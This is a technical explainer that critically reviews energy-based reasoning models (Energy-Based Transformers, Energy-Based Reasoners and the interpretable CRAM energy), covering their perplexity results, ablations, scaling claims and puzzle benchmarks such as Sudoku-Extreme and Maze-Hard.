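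The largest EBTs have about 800 million parameters, and the longest training run took about 1,300 hours of computation on A100 chips. Existing language models have an incompatible architecture, so Gladstone and colleagues could not convert one by further training and had to train every EBT from scratch.

EBTs also do badly when one input has many different good answers. In small experiments with captioned photographs, where hundreds of pictures might fit a caption like "giraffe with a long neck", the models often produced blurred images. Gladstone and colleagues think that training merges the minima for the different pictures into one. The square-root example shows how this can happen. An energy could have minima at both 2 and −2, but unrolled training compares the final candidate with whichever answer the current example contains, and the random start carries no information about which one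 that is. For a final candidate $\hat{y}$, the average squared error is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(\hat{y} - 2)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(\hat{y} + 2)^2 = \hat{y}^2 + 4$$

which is lowest at 0. The training method thus brings back the averaging that a learned energy could have avoided.

This averaging is harmless for a single token. If "dog" and "cat" are equally likely, averaging the two answers puts half the probability on each, which is the correct prediction. But the average of two good sentences is usually not a good sentence. Gladstone and colleagues would prefer an energy defined over a whole text, and they say the main obstacle to minimizing such an energy is that there are many possible answers.

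## Whether extra steps help Energy-Based Transformers reason

Gladstone and colleagues report that extra computation at test time improves an EBT's predictions of unfamiliar text by up to 29%. This is a gain in perplexity, not in the number of problems that the model solves. Perplexity measures how much probability a model gives to the tokens that actually come next. If those tokens received probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$, the perplexity is

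$$\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_i\Big)$$

A model with a perplexity of 50 is, on average, as uncertain as if 50 tokens were equally likely, so lower perplexity is better.

The EBT in these experiments had only 6.2 million parameters, not counting the layers that handle the vocabulary, and was trained on about 33 billion tokens of web text. Models this small get few benchmark answers right, so Gladstone and colleagues instead measured how well the EBT predicted the text of the benchmarks. They used four benchmarks: GSM8K (school math word problems), SQuAD (questions about short passages), and two sets from the BIG-bench collection, one of elementary math questions and one called Dyck languages, where the task is to close a series of brackets in the right order.

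### What a 29% gain in perplexity amounts to

A 29% drop in perplexity, for example from 100 to 71, raises the typical probability of the correct token from 1% to 1.4%, but the model's first choice may stay the same. Suppose a model gives 90% to one of two tokens and 10% to the other, and the first token is correct only half the time. Its perplexity is $1/\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1}$, or 3.3. Lowering the 90% to 60% reduces the perplexity to 2.0, a drop of 39%, although the model still picks the same token every time.

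Refinement steps might help on unfamiliar text partly by making overconfident predictions more cautious. The published experiments don't rule this out. One test would be to count how often the most probable token is correct. Another would be to flatten an ordinary transformer's probabilities by dividing its scores by a constant, and measure how much of the gain this achieves.

The 29% average over the four benchmarks is also hard to reconcile with the ablation below. There, the best gain on Dyck languages was 18.7%, even though extra computation is supposed to help most on that benchmark. The higher average may come from a longer search or more candidates, but Gladstone and colleagues do not explain the difference.

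### More steps or more candidates

Gladstone and colleagues tested which parts of the training method matter by training versions of the EBT without each part and measuring the gains on Dyck languages. The first column of numbers shows how much perplexity falls when the model takes more steps on one candidate. The second shows how much it falls when the model also uses energy-based selection.

| Version | More steps | More steps and selection |
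|---|---|---|
| Full method | 7.19% | 18.7% |
| Without Langevin noise | 17.2% | 17.0% |
| Without replay buffer | 14.8% | 17.8% |
| Without random number of steps | 0.00% | 9.65% |
| Without random step size | −1.47% | 0.19% |

In the full method, selection raises the gain from 7.19% to 18.7%, but much of that increase only makes up for the harm that Langevin noise does to each search. Without the noise, extra steps alone reach a gain of 17.2%, and selection adds nothing. A single candidate that takes more steps can therefore achieve over nine tenths of the best gain with a fraction of the computation.

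Selecting among candidate predictions can help only if the candidates differ. Without noise, searches from different random starts probably reach nearly the same prediction, so selection would make little difference. More surprisingly, removing the replay buffer, which is meant to support long searches, doubled the gain from extra steps.

The last two rows show that a learned energy does not automatically make extra steps useful. When every training search had the same number of steps, further steps at test time did not improve the predictions. With a fixed step size, they made the predictions slightly worse, and selection barely offset this. This fits the earlier point that unrolled training tunes the energy to one particular search, so the energy supports a longer search only if training has varied the search.

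Each percentage is relative to that version's own starting perplexity, so the table does not show which version ends up predicting best. A version that starts out worse has more room to improve. Gladstone and colleagues also used a single random seed, so a difference of a point or two, such as that between 17.2% and 18.7%, could be due to chance.

### Unfamiliar text, longer training and hard tokens

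Extra computation helped more on text that was less like the training data. Gladstone and colleagues measure unfamiliarity by dividing the perplexity on a benchmark by the perplexity on the pretraining data. Their published scores give ratios of 1.3 for GSM8K, 1.6 for SQuAD, 2.2 for the math questions and 3.7 for Dyck languages, and the gains rose roughly linearly with this ratio. But the trend is based on only five points, including one for the pretraining data. The ratio also doesn't distinguish unfamiliar text from text that is hard for any model to predict, and a high perplexity leaves more room for improvement.

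Selection became more useful as training went on. Choosing among five candidates lowered perplexity by 4–8% early in training and by 10–14% later. Gladstone and colleagues project this growth to 15 trillion tokens, the amount used for the language model Llama 3 and over 400 times as much as their EBT had seen. However, they found the growth only on the Dyck languages benchmark, and suggest that perplexity may not be a completely linear measure. One benchmark is a weak basis for such a long extrapolation.

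The energy seems to follow the difficulty of individual tokens. In two example sentences, it fell quickly for easy tokens such as "the" and "but", while for "fox" and "problem" it stayed high and did not settle. A model could use this to stop early on easy tokens and continue on hard ones, but the inference algorithm takes the same number of steps for every token. The experiments therefore measure the effect of a longer search for all tokens and do not test matching the search to each token's difficulty.

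### Perplexity on the reasoning benchmarks

The comparison model, Transformer++, follows an improved recipe for ordinary transformers. Both models were the same size and were trained on the same amount of text.

| Text | Transformer++ | EBT | EBT's difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | 31.36 | 33.43 | +6.6% |
| GSM8K | 49.6 | 43.3 | −12.7% |
| SQuAD | 52.3 | 53.1 | +1.5% |
| BIG-bench math questions | 79.8 | 72.6 | −9.0% |
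| BIG-bench Dyck languages | 131.5 | 125.3 | −4.7% |

The EBT had a higher pretraining perplexity than the ordinary transformer, meaning it was worse at predicting text like its training data, but it did better on three of the four benchmarks. A model with a higher pretraining perplexity usually does worse on other text too, so this result is the best evidence that EBTs generalize better than ordinary transformers. Gladstone and colleagues attribute it to the EBT learning to check predictions instead of making them directly.

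Gladstone and colleagues do not state how many steps the EBT took for these scores, so readers cannot tell from the table how much the extra steps contributed. The two models also differed in compute, since an EBT takes several times as much to train.

A lower perplexity on GSM8K also does not mean that the EBT solved more problems. Most tokens in a word problem are ordinary words, and a model can get better at predicting those without getting better at arithmetic. On Dyck languages, an 18.7% drop from 125.3 would still leave a perplexity of 102, even though the task uses only a few kinds of brackets.

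### Giving an ordinary transformer the same compute

In the abstract of their 2025 preprint, Gladstone and colleagues write that extra computation improves EBTs "by 29% more than the Transformer++". The Transformer++ baseline could not improve, because an ordinary transformer gives the same next-token probabilities however often it runs, and the experiment included no other way for it to use more compute. Language models usually use extra compute through chain of thought, writing out intermediate reasoning before they answer, but Gladstone and colleagues found that this did not help models as small as theirs.

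The comparison doesn't show what an ordinary transformer could do with the same compute per token. Gladstone and colleagues count each refinement step as one forward pass, which leaves out the backward pass that computes the gradient. The backward pass takes about as much computation as the forward pass, because it doesn't need gradients for the weights. Serendeep Rudraraju also estimates, in the blog post *Energy-Based Transformers* (2026), that a refinement step takes about as much compute as two ordinary passes.

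On this count, refining five candidates for three steps each takes 30 passes, and scoring the results takes another five. An ordinary transformer with 35 times as many parameters, roughly 215 million instead of 6 million, would need about the same compute per token. Larger transformers generally reach much lower perplexities. The larger model would also take more compute to train than the small EBT, so the comparison would not be entirely fair to the EBT either. Still, judging whether refinement is a good use of compute requires a comparison like this.

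A looped model, which applies the same block of layers repeatedly with a learned update, would be an even closer comparison because it can also take more steps on one token. Gladstone and colleagues discuss looped models but did not train one as a baseline. Rudraraju sets out the skeptical view that an EBT is a transformer with iterative refinement and that the energy adds little beyond a way of describing it. Testing this view would require an experiment that keeps the steps and removes the energy. IRED's comparison with a diffusion model came close to that on puzzles, where following the gradient of an energy worked much better than a learned update, but no such result exists for text.

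### The cost of training to equal perplexity

The other main claim about EBTs is that, during pretraining, their perplexity falls up to 35% more steeply than that of ordinary transformers as the amount of data or the size of the model grows. Gladstone and colleagues found a steeper slope whether they varied data, batch size, depth, width, parameters or compute. They again found an advantage of up to 35% when they trained larger models, with 49 million parameters outside the vocabulary layers, on about 131 billion tokens from another collection of web text.

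Most of these experiments used the System 1 version, but the 29% gain from extra steps comes from the System 2 version. The System 2 version improved at least as fast with more training, though it started from a higher perplexity. The two headline numbers therefore do not describe a single model with both advantages.

The 35% figure applies to data. For parameters and compute, Gladstone and colleagues describe the EBT's advantage in scaling rate as slight. In a post about the paper, they concede that at the sizes they tested, EBTs still had worse perplexity when compared by either parameters or compute. *Transformers Energized* (2025), an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that EBTs needed about ten times as much compute as ordinary transformers to reach the same perplexity, and improved about 3% faster as compute increased further.

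Neither number appears in the text of the paper, so both seem to come from reading its plot. The first number is plausible, because a System 1 model with two steps takes 6.7 times the training compute of an ordinary transformer of the same size. If the EBT's perplexity is still a little worse, it needs more compute to catch up, which could bring the factor to about ten.

*Transformers Energized* suggests that larger EBTs may become the more efficient choice, but a 3% advantage in slope is too small for that. Suppose both curves are straight lines on a plot with a logarithmic compute axis. A tenfold increase in compute then helps the EBT as much as a $10^{1.03}$-fold increase helps the ordinary transformer. The EBT starts a factor of ten behind, which is one unit on the logarithmic scale, and gains 0.03 units with each tenfold increase. It would need

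$$\frac{1}{0.03} \approx 33$$

tenfold increases to draw level. The largest models in this comparison used about $10^{20}$ operations, so the curves would meet at about $10^{53}$.

The point where the curves meet depends heavily on the slope. A summary of the conference version of Gladstone and colleagues' paper on the website Paper Notes gives an advantage of 8.97% for compute. With that advantage, the curves would meet after 11 tenfold increases, at about $10^{31}$ operations, which is still far beyond any training run to date. With an advantage of 35%, three tenfold increases would be enough, but nobody has reported such an advantage for compute. Gladstone and colleagues note that they took their learning rates and model shapes from work on ordinary transformers, so better settings for EBTs might narrow the gap.

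EBTs could be attractive where text is scarce and compute is plentiful. In their post, Gladstone and colleagues estimate that an EBT would need fewer than 20 trillion tokens where an ordinary transformer needs 30 trillion. But a ratio of slopes does not determine how much data is saved, which also depends on where the two curves start. The comparison should also give the ordinary transformer the extra compute, for example through a larger model or several passes over the same text.

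For video, the EBTs had a higher loss than Transformer++ at small sizes but improved about 33% faster as the models grew. Gladstone and colleagues report this for width and number of parameters because those trends were the most linear. They describe the video trends as less consistent than those for text.

### Denoising photographs

The image experiments do have a baseline that can use extra steps. Gladstone and colleagues trained an EBT and a diffusion transformer (DiT) to remove noise from photographs, then tested both at the training noise level and at twice that level. They scored the results by peak signal-to-noise ratio, where higher is better, and mean squared error per pixel.

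| Model | Ratio, training noise | Ratio, double noise | Error, training noise | Error, double noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiT | 26.58 | 19.56 | 142.98 | 718.7 |
| EBT | 27.25 | 23.29 | 122.55 | 305.2 |

When the noise was doubled, both models did best when they cleaned the image three times, each time starting from their previous output. The EBT used one step per round and the DiT used 100, for totals of 3 and 300 steps. Counting the EBT's gradient computations raises its total to about 6 passes, which is still 98% fewer than the DiT's. Gladstone and colleagues tried several ways of running the DiT and reported the best one. Running the EBT three times at this noise level, which it had not seen in training, clearly helped, even without the techniques that the System 2 version needs for text.

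Whether the energy explains the lead over the DiT is less clear. The EBT learned to minimize squared error, which is also what both scores measure. A diffusion model learns to produce one plausible clean image, so it does worse on such a measure. In the square-root example, always answering 0 gives a squared error of 4, while guessing 2 or −2 at random gives an error of 0 or 16, which averages 8. The experiment did not include a one-pass network trained on squared error, which would have shown how much of the lead comes from the training objective. However, Gladstone and colleagues found the EBT's images less blurry than the DiT's, which would not be expected from the difference in objectives.

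They also tested what the two networks had learned about images by training a simple classifier on their internal features. The classifier picked the correct category out of 1,000 for 5.32% of images using the EBT's features and 0.31% using the DiT's. Random guessing would get 0.1%, so both sets of features were poor, though the EBT's were much better.

### The conference version and later work

The abstract of the ICLR 2026 version keeps the preprint's main numbers but describes them differently. The preprint's abstract claimed the "up to 35%" advantage for data, batch size, parameters, compute and depth together, and the new abstract drops this list. It also presents the 29% as an improvement in the EBT's own performance and no longer compares it with a baseline that could not improve. Both changes bring the wording closer to the evidence. However, the new abstract adds that EBTs "outperform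 the Transformer++ approach", which is not true of perplexity at equal compute.

As of October 2026, there is no known independent replication of the scaling or inference results, and no known EBT with more than the original 800 million parameters. Rudraraju had found no replication by May 2026, ten months after the preprint. Replication matters more than usual here because the training is so sensitive to its settings and the main claims are extrapolations from small models.

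Other researchers have started to use the design. Rudraraju describes EBT-Policy, a 2025 robot controller that chooses its actions in 2 steps, while a diffusion-based controller takes 100. This is evidence that an energy can shorten a search, but it isn't evidence that a longer search gives better answers. *Metacognitive Reasoning in Energy Based Models using Instance Based Learning Theory* (2026) combines an EBT with a model of how people make decisions by recalling similar cases, and uses the EBT's internal representations to judge which cases are similar. In their post, Gladstone and colleagues predicted that EBTs or a variant would be fairly common within three years.

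## Energy-Based Reasoners on Sudoku, mazes and graph coloring

*Energy-Based Reasoners* (William Chen, Alexi Gladstone and colleagues, November 2026) compares energy descent with the learned update of a looped model. This comparison was missing for EBTs, though the paper makes it on puzzles rather than text. Its model (EBR) has the layers of a looped model but uses them to compute an energy, which scores an internal state rather than the answer itself.

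### Sudoku-Extreme and Maze-Hard

Researchers usually test small looped models on two sets of puzzles. Sudoku-Extreme has 1,000 training puzzles and 422,786 test puzzles, all very hard. Shuffling each training puzzle in ways that respect the rules, such as swapping two digits throughout the board, yields about a million training boards. An answer counts only if all 81 cells are right. Maze-Hard has 1,000 training mazes and 1,000 test mazes on a 30×30 grid, with shortest paths of more than 110 steps. The answer must match the path stored in the dataset, even if another path is just as short.

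*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) reports that a network with 27 million parameters solved none of the test Sudokus or mazes in a single pass. The paper's Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) alternates between updating an internal scratchpad and updating its current answer. It solved 87.4% of the Sudokus and 85.3% of the mazes, but it used a different architecture for each, and the Sudoku version solved no mazes.

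### An energy over internal states

For a Sudoku, an EBR's state is 81 vectors, one per cell, each made up of 256 numbers that start as noise. A linear layer maps each vector to a digit. IREM, IRED and EBTs refine the answer directly, whereas an EBR's state can also hold intermediate results that are not part of the answer.

To compute the energy, the network adds an encoding of the puzzle to the state $z$ and passes the sum through two transformer blocks. A small final layer turns the output for each cell $i$ into a number $e_i$, and the energy is

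$$E(z, x) = \sum_i \phi(e_i)$$

where $\phi$ leaves the number unchanged on every task except mazes. Each $e_i$ depends on the whole board, because attention passes information between cells.

Chen and colleagues found that a plain sum failed on mazes because it gave negative values to cells on the path, so a long detour could have a lower energy than the shortest path. They fixed this by choosing a $\phi$ that makes every term positive, but the fix depended on the designers knowing what a good answer looks like.

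Each refinement step adds noise to the state, takes a gradient step from the noisy state, and rescales the result:

$$\tilde{z} = z + \sigma \xi, \qquad z \leftarrow \Pi\big(\tilde{z} - \alpha \nabla E(\tilde{z}, x)\big)$$

Here $\xi$ is the random noise, and $\Pi$ projects each cell's vector onto a sphere by scaling it to a length of 16. On Sudoku, the noise level $\sigma$ falls from 0.4 to 0.05 during the search, so the noise starts at about 40% of the state vector's length and ends at 5%. The projection keeps the state from growing without limit and prevents the search from lowering the energy just by making the vectors longer.

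Only the part of the gradient that runs along the sphere can move the state, since the projection cancels the rest. An EBR measures the length of that part every 21 steps and stops when it falls below a threshold. When it runs several searches, it uses the energy to choose among their answers. An EBR therefore uses the same function to update the state, decide when to stop and select an answer. TRM, by contrast, trains a separate output to predict whether its current answer is right.

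### Training in segments

Training divides each search into segments of up to 21 steps, with at most four segments for a Sudoku. The loss scores the answers decoded from the last seven states of a segment, giving more weight to later ones, and training backpropagates through only those seven steps. It then updates the weights and continues the search from where it stopped. The first segment has at most 15 steps, so a training search can last up to 78 steps, while the program stores only the information needed to backpropagate through seven. Most EBTs were trained on searches of two or three steps.

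Chen and colleagues add a convergence loss, which links settling down to being right. Let $r$ be the average relative change of the state over the last two steps of a segment. On Sudoku, training converts it into a score

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(0.25 - r)/0.05}}$$

and treats $p$ as the predicted probability that the answer is correct. If the state is still changing by 15% per step, $p$ is 0.88. The loss is then 0.13 if the answer is right and 2.13 if it is wrong. Training thus makes the state settle at right answers and keep moving at wrong ones. The stopping rule depends on this, because a gradient can be small at a spurious minimum as well. The convergence loss discourages such minima, but only where training searches reach them.

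The last part of the method runs $K$ searches from different starting points and trains on the one whose answer is closest to the solution. The other searches continue into the next segment, where one of them may be selected for training instead. On Sudoku, $K$ is 2.

### Puzzles with several solutions

Chen and colleagues also avoid the averaging that unrolled training causes when one input has several right answers. They compare each candidate with the nearest known solution, so in the square-root example a candidate at 1.5 is pulled toward 2 rather than −2. To keep all searches from ending at the same solution, training reuses a solution only after assigning 75% of those known for that input.

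They tested this on partly filled queens boards and on graphs to be colored with three colors. For each input they drew 20 answers and measured coverage, the share of distinct valid solutions among them. On 10×10 boards, the EBR's coverage was 92.0%, compared with 57.5% for GRAM, a looped model with random updates. GRAM's developers count coverage a little differently, and by their formula the EBR's score is 89.3%. On graphs with 10 nodes, the EBR left no conflicting edges with a single answer per graph, while GRAM left 31 over 192 test graphs. However, these graphs are so small that a program could try all 59,049 colorings of one, whereas the graphs on which Oarga and Du's summed energies failed had up to 100 nodes.

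The success on queens boards comes mainly from the matching. On 8×8 boards, an EBR trained without it gave a valid answer 65.4% of the time, about as often as TRM at 66.8%. Training on the better of two searches raised the EBR's rate to 72.2%, and matching to the nearest solution raised it to 100%. With only two known solutions per training board, the rate was 90.7%. Chen and colleagues did not train a looped model with the same matching, so the matching may also work without an energy.

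Memorization may also explain part of the result. The eight-queens puzzle has only 92 solutions, and the 4,376 training boards come from removing queens from those solutions. Nearly every solution to a test board must therefore have appeared in training, so a model could do well by remembering the solutions and finding one that fits the board.

### Accuracy on Sudoku and mazes

Several looped models seek states that stop changing but don't use an energy function. *Equilibrium Reasoners* (Huang, Geng and Kolter, 2026) trains a model like TRM from random starting states and adds noise to its updates. *Fixed-Point Reasoners* (Movahedi, Milovanović and colleagues, 2026) uses a single state and stops when an update hardly changes it. Looped Flows (2026) trains a looped model to remove noise. The table gives the percentage of puzzles each model solved, with the number of searches in brackets if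 it ran several.

| Model | Parameters | Sudoku, one search | Sudoku, several searches | Maze-Hard, one search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRM | 5–7 million | 87.4 | – | 85.3 |
| Equilibrium Reasoner | 5–7 million | 93.0 | 99.8 (128) | – |
| Fixed-Point Reasoner | 7 million | 94.2 | – | 87.0 |
| Looped Flows | 5–7 million | 97.9 | 99.3 (5) | 86.7 |
| EBR | 1.8 million | 99.4 | 99.9 (5) | 87.4 |

The EBR has the best scores in the table and the fewest parameters, though much smaller energy functions can also solve such puzzles. A model can also reach this accuracy without an energy function. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (Glass, Zhang and Swoboda, 2026) cites a diffusion model that solved 99.90% of Sudoku-Extreme by repeating a learned update.

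The EBR's lead over TRM on mazes is less secure. When a maze has several shortest paths, the dataset stores the one chosen by a fixed rule. TRM's training code rotates and flips each maze together with its path, and the new path often breaks that rule. Glass and colleagues found that TRM solved 84.6% of the test mazes without this augmentation and only 11.7% with it. When they recomputed the path for every rotated or flipped maze, TRM reached 94.5% at its best checkpoint, above the EBR's 87.4%. Chen and colleagues trained without augmentation, so the closest comparison is the EBR's 87.4% against TRM's 84.6%. If any shortest path counts as correct, the EBR solves 94.1%.

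### Longer searches and early stopping

The EBR's accuracy on Sudoku kept rising when searches ran for many more than the four segments used in training:

| Segments per search | One search | Five searches |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 92.0% | 99.2% |
| 16 | 96.8% | 99.7% |
| 32 | 98.7% | 99.8% |
| 64 | 99.4% | 99.9% |

With one search, each doubling of its length removes more than half of the remaining errors, although the gains shrink in percentage points. The longest searches take 1,344 steps, about 17 times as many as the longest in training. Restarting works about as well as continuing. Eight searches of 8 segments solved 99.6% of the puzzles, and one search of 64 segments, which takes the same total number of steps, solved 99.4%.

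Energy-based models are not the only ones that can benefit from a longer search, since looped models also improve when run for more rounds of updates than in training. In the figures that Chen and colleagues reproduce, TRM's score rises from 83.6% at 16 rounds, the number used in training, to 92.1% at 320.

Stopping the search when the gradient norm falls below 0.2 cut computation by a factor of 10.8. The average search ended after 5.6 segments, with the same accuracy as 64 segments. Running a fixed 8 segments per puzzle uses more computation on average but solves only 92.0%, so the reduction must come from stopping early on easy puzzles and continuing on hard ones. In IRED the user chose when to stop, and EBTs took the same number of steps for every token, so this is the clearest evidence from these systems that an energy-based model can match its computation to the input. Accuracy hardly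 changes for thresholds between 0.1 and 1, but it drops to 74.2% at 5.

A looped model can also save computation by stopping early. Huang and colleagues trained an extra output to determine when to stop. On a smaller set of Sudokus, this reduced the average search from 64 rounds to 10.9 and lowered accuracy by 0.8 percentage points.

Chen and colleagues also report that EBRs need 345 times less computation than Equilibrium Reasoners for similar accuracy. They got that figure by comparing EBR searches that stop early with 128 Equilibrium Reasoner searches that all run for 64 rounds. Without early stopping, eight EBR searches take about 32 times less computation than those 128. This is still a large advantage, especially since every EBR step needs a gradient. One reason is that the EBR network is small, so a segment takes half as much computation as a round of TRM.

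### How much the energy contributes

Chen and colleagues changed one part of the EBR at a time and retrained it on Sudoku-Extreme, using a single random seed. They trained every version except the last on one search per puzzle.

| Version | One search | Five searches |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 98.96% | 99.79% |
| Learned update instead of energy descent | 60.05% | 76.59% |
| No convergence loss | 45.32% | 63.12% |
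| Learned stopping output instead of convergence loss | 92.42% | 95.56% |
| Fixed step size | 97.59% | 99.39% |
| Training on the better of two searches | 99.36% | 99.90% |

Neither the energy nor the convergence loss is enough alone. A model that descends an energy without the convergence loss does worse than one that uses a learned update with it. Chen and colleagues think the model overfits when it has no good way to stop training on puzzles it has already solved, which would explain why a learned stopping output recovers most of the lost performance. Looped models also seem to need a way to stop, since Huang and colleagues' model improved from 76.5% to 84.8% when they let it stop early during training.

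The drop from 98.96% to 60.05% is the most direct evidence that following the gradient of an energy works better than a learned update. IRED's lead over a diffusion model also supports this, but the EBR comparison changed only the update. However, Chen and colleagues caution that the version with a learned update is not a tuned looped model. It keeps the EBR's settings, including a single state and self-attention, both known to hurt looped models on Sudoku. Jolicoeur-Martineau found that TRM's accuracy fell from 87.4% to 74.7% with self-attention and to 71.9% with a single state.

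Glass and colleagues trained a plain looped model with a single state, which solved 99.3% of its training puzzles but only 55.0% of the test puzzles, so it had overfitted. They then made each number in the state a moving average of the network's outputs. Some numbers change quickly and others slowly, and the model reads its answer only from the slow ones. This raised the test score to 91.2%, or 96.7% with four times as many rounds as in training. A learned update can therefore make up most of the 39-point drop without an energy.

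Energy descent may help for a similar reason. A gradient step adjusts the old state instead of replacing it, and an update that has to be the gradient of one function has less freedom to fit the training puzzles. Separating these effects would require training a looped model of the same size as the EBR with both the moving averages and the convergence loss.

### What a scalar energy adds to a looped model

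A learned update that doesn't descend an energy can circle the right answer without reaching it. For example, if the state consists of two numbers and each update rotates it by 90 degrees around the answer, it will circle forever. Movahedi and colleagues observed such oscillation in looped models and reduced it by damping, which moves the state only part of the way to its new value. In the example, moving halfway multiplies the distance to the answer by about 0.71 per step. Gradient descent on a smooth energy can't rotate around a minimum in this way, because the energy's matrix of second derivatives is symmetric. Near the minimum, each step multiplies the error along each of several fixed directions by $1 - \alpha k$, where $\alpha$ is the step size and $k$ is the curvature in that direction. Descent can still overshoot if the step size is too large.

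A looped model has less need of an energy to decide when to stop, because it can use the size of its last update. That rule may work even if the state never settles. *Reasoning on the Simplex* (2026) reports a Sudoku on which the Fixed-Point Reasoner stopped with the right answer, although running it further did not make its updates any smaller. A state can also settle on a wrong answer. In *Spherical Fixed-Point Reasoners* (2026), giving the input more influence on each update made the state settle quickly at a point that no longer solved the puzzle. The Fixed-Point Reasoner's published score of 94.2% also took a lot of computation, with up to 35,000 applications of the network allowed per puzzle. When Glass and colleagues trained it on the same puzzles with less computation, it reached only 71.1% at its best checkpoints.

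The energy is most clearly useful for choosing among finished searches. If two states have both stopped changing, the size of the last update does little to show which is right, but their energies can still differ. Huang and colleagues select the search that has settled most, and found this reliable only after training with random starts and noise. With ordinary TRM, this method could do worse than a majority vote. For EBRs, choosing the lowest energy picked the right answer more often than choosing the smallest gradient, and nearly as often as a perfect checker would have. Three searches were enough to reach 99.85% this way.

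It is not obvious why this works so well, since the loss, as with EBTs, never compares the energies of two finished searches. Part of the reason may be that wrong searches usually keep moving and so never reach a local minimum of the energy. But selection by energy also beat selection by gradient, so the energy must contain some information about correctness beyond whether the search has settled.

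## CRAM, a small energy whose learned weights can be read

An EBR computes its energy with a transformer of 1.8 million parameters, so it is hard to tell from the weights why low energy goes with correct answers. In *Classical Energies Learn to Reason 1,000× Faster than Looped Models*, Hoover, Blayney and Whittington (2026) train CRAM (Compact Reasoning Associative Memory), an energy whose weights a person can read.

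CRAM learns costs for pairs of cells. When every cell holds a definite value, the energy of a board $y$ is

$$E(y) = \sum_{i<j} K_{ij}(y_i, y_j) + \sum_i B_i(y_i)$$

where $K_{ij}(a, b)$ is the cost of having $a$ in cell $i$ and $b$ in cell $j$, and $B_i(a)$ is the cost of $a$ in cell $i$ by itself. In 1985, Hopfield and David Tank used energies of this kind to look for short tours through a set of cities, but they set the costs by hand. CRAM learns them from solved puzzles.

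### Two cells and two values

For a Sudoku with 55 empty cells, the normalizing constant $Z(x)$ is a sum over $9^{55}$ boards. CRAM avoids computing this sum by training on the pseudolikelihood, which compares the solution only with the 440 boards that differ from it in one of those cells. This is contrastive training in which every single-cell change is a wrong answer, and it does not require backpropagating errors through a search.

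Take two cells that can each hold a 1 or a 2, and suppose the rule is that they must differ. The solved examples are 12 and 21. The four pair costs start at zero. The single-cell costs stay at zero, because each cell holds each digit equally often. For the solution 12, the probability of the first digit given the second is

$$q = \frac{e^{-K(1,2)}}{e^{-K(1,2)} + e^{-K(2,2)}}$$

and the loss for that cell is $-\log q$. At the start $q$ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. The second cell adds the same comparison with $K(1,1)$ in place of $K(2,2)$. Averaged over both cells and both examples, the loss has a slope of 1/4 in $K(1,2)$ and $K(2,1)$, and of −1/4 in $K(1,1)$ and $K(2,2)$. One update with a learning rate of 4 therefore sets the cost of equal digits to 1 and the cost of different digits to −1. Now $q$ is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13.

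Suppose a new puzzle gives the first digit as 1 and the search starts from the board 11, which has energy 1. CRAM uses Gibbs sampling, which redraws one cell at a time with probabilities proportional to $\exp(-E/T)$, where $T$ is the temperature. It draws a 2 for the second cell with probability 0.88 at $T = 1$ and 0.98 at $T = 0.5$. The search stops when the energy falls to a threshold, the highest energy of any training solution plus a small tolerance. Both training solutions have energy −1, so the search continues at 11 and stops at 12.

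On a real Sudoku, CRAM searches from four random boards at once and mostly redraws cells whose local energy is higher than in solved puzzles. Gibbs sampling sometimes raises the energy, which helps the search leave a local minimum.

Hoover and colleagues also trained the same energy in other ways. Pseudolikelihood reached 99% accuracy on Sudoku in 50 milliseconds. Passing errors back through only the last refinement step took 4.6 seconds to reach the same accuracy. Unrolled training through all ten steps solved 48.8% of the puzzles after about five hours. On mazes without loops, however, every method worked.

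### What the designers supplied for each task

Hoover and colleagues chose a form of energy and a starting board to suit each puzzle, but they did not give CRAM any of the rules.

| Task | Structure of the costs | Trainable parameters | Starting board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku-Extreme | Separate costs for every pair of cells | 263,169 | Random digits |
| Maze-Unique | Only adjacent cells interact, with the same costs everywhere | 18 | Every open cell on the path |
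| Queens, 8×8 | Cost depends only on the relative position of two cells | 113 | Only the given queens |
| Graph coloring, 8 nodes | Separate costs for every pair of nodes, adjusted by the graph's edges | 7,332 | Random colors |

For Sudoku, the digits were also relabeled at random during training to teach the model that they are interchangeable. Maze-Unique consists of 30×30 mazes with exactly one path from start to goal. The learned energy for these mazes has 18 parameters: four for each direction (horizontal, vertical and two diagonals), covering the on/off combinations of two neighboring cells, and two for a cell by itself.

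In all four tasks, the energy is also assumed to be a sum over pairs of cells. This suits Sudoku, queens and coloring especially well, since their rules forbid certain pairs.

### Accuracy, training time and computation

Hoover and colleagues retrained the other models on the same type of chip. The most accurate looped model was Tiny Recursive Message Passing, whose training code they had to rebuild from its paper.

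| Model | Sudoku-Extreme solved | Maze-Unique solved | Operations per Sudoku | Sudoku training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRM | 85.73% | 92.23% | 411 billion | 2.5 hours |
| Tiny Recursive Message Passing | 99.87% | 99.23% | 4,570 billion | 9.0 hours |
| EBR | 99.85% | 89.80% | 337 billion | 2.8 hours |
| CRAM | 99.996% | 100% | 2.0 billion | 0.042 seconds |

CRAM took 0.132 seconds to train on the mazes. These times leave out up to 0.9 seconds of start-up, but even with that included, CRAM would still train thousands of times faster than any looped model on either puzzle. The comparison of maze accuracies is less fair, because TRM and the EBR ran with settings from Maze-Hard, whereas Hoover and colleagues chose CRAM's settings on held-out Maze-Unique mazes.

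At its highest accuracy, 99.86%, the model from *Energy-Based Reasoners* used the fewest operations of the looped baselines. CRAM matched that accuracy with 282 times fewer operations. The count excludes comparisons, memory lookups and random-number generation for every model. These probably make up a larger share of CRAM's work than of a large network's, so the difference in running time may be smaller.

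CRAM's median computation rose 22-fold from the easiest Sudokus to the hardest, by the dataset's difficulty rating. The EBR's searches stopped at different times, but their median computation barely changed with difficulty. This qualifies the earlier evidence that an EBR matches its computation to the input.

### The rules of Sudoku in the weights

In every training run on Sudoku, CRAM learned a positive energy for equal digits on exactly the 810 pairs of cells that share a row, column or box. A penalty on the size of these energies pushed them to zero for all other pairs. Anyone can compare the learned pairs with the rules of Sudoku and see that the list is complete.

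The weights also make the stopping rule reliable. Each clash adds to the energy, and a board without clashes has an energy of almost exactly zero whatever its clues. One threshold therefore works for all puzzles, whereas EBT training does nothing to make energies comparable between inputs. In 1,238,358 test searches, CRAM never stopped at a wrong board, and its 51 failures all ran out of time. When the EBR's gradient rule stopped a search early, the board was wrong 0.21% of the time.

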